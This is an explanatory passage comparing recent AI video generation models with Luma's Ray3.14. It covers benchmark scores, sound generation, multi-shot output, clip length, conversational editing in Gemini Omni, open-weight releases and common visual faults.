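快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) gives the October image-to-video results from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark: 71.46 for MiniMax H3, 67.38 for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, 66.63 for Wan 3.0 and 64.63 for Seedance 2.5. A model gets a zero for any task it can't complete, including when its moderation blocks the request or the clip would exceed the model's maximum length. This lowered the scores of Seedance and Gemini Omni, so the ranking partly measures what each company allows. The report doesn't mention Luma.

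Most of these leading models can do things that Ray3.14 can't. For most users, the largest difference is that Ray3.14 can't generate sound. Seedance 2.0 generates stereo dialogue, effects and background noise together with the picture, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

Seedance 2.0 also generates several shots in one run, with cuts between them, which helps characters and settings stay the same from shot to shot. Ray3.14 makes each shot separately.

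Clips have also become longer. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) gives 15 to 30 seconds as the standard length in November 2026 and describes built-in sound as a basic expectation. Ray3.14 reaches 30 seconds only by extending a 5- or 10-second clip.

Google's Gemini Omni accepts any combination of text, images, sound and video as input. Google's *隆重推出 Gemini Omni* describes editing by conversation, where each instruction builds on the last. A user could film a sculpture, ask the model to make it out of bubbles, and then change the background without starting again. In Luma's Modify Video, the user instead sets a strength and writes a prompt for each edit.

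Some of the newer models also have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. One of these, MiniMax H3, came second for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis. Luma offers Ray3.14 only through its own app and Adobe's.

The newest models still share some of Ray3.14's faults. In November, DoNews introduced a test of Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Wan 3.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview by listing common complaints from people who make AI videos: a lead character's face changes between shots, products don't match the reference picture, noodles twist unnaturally when lifted, and shop signs have garbled Chinese characters.
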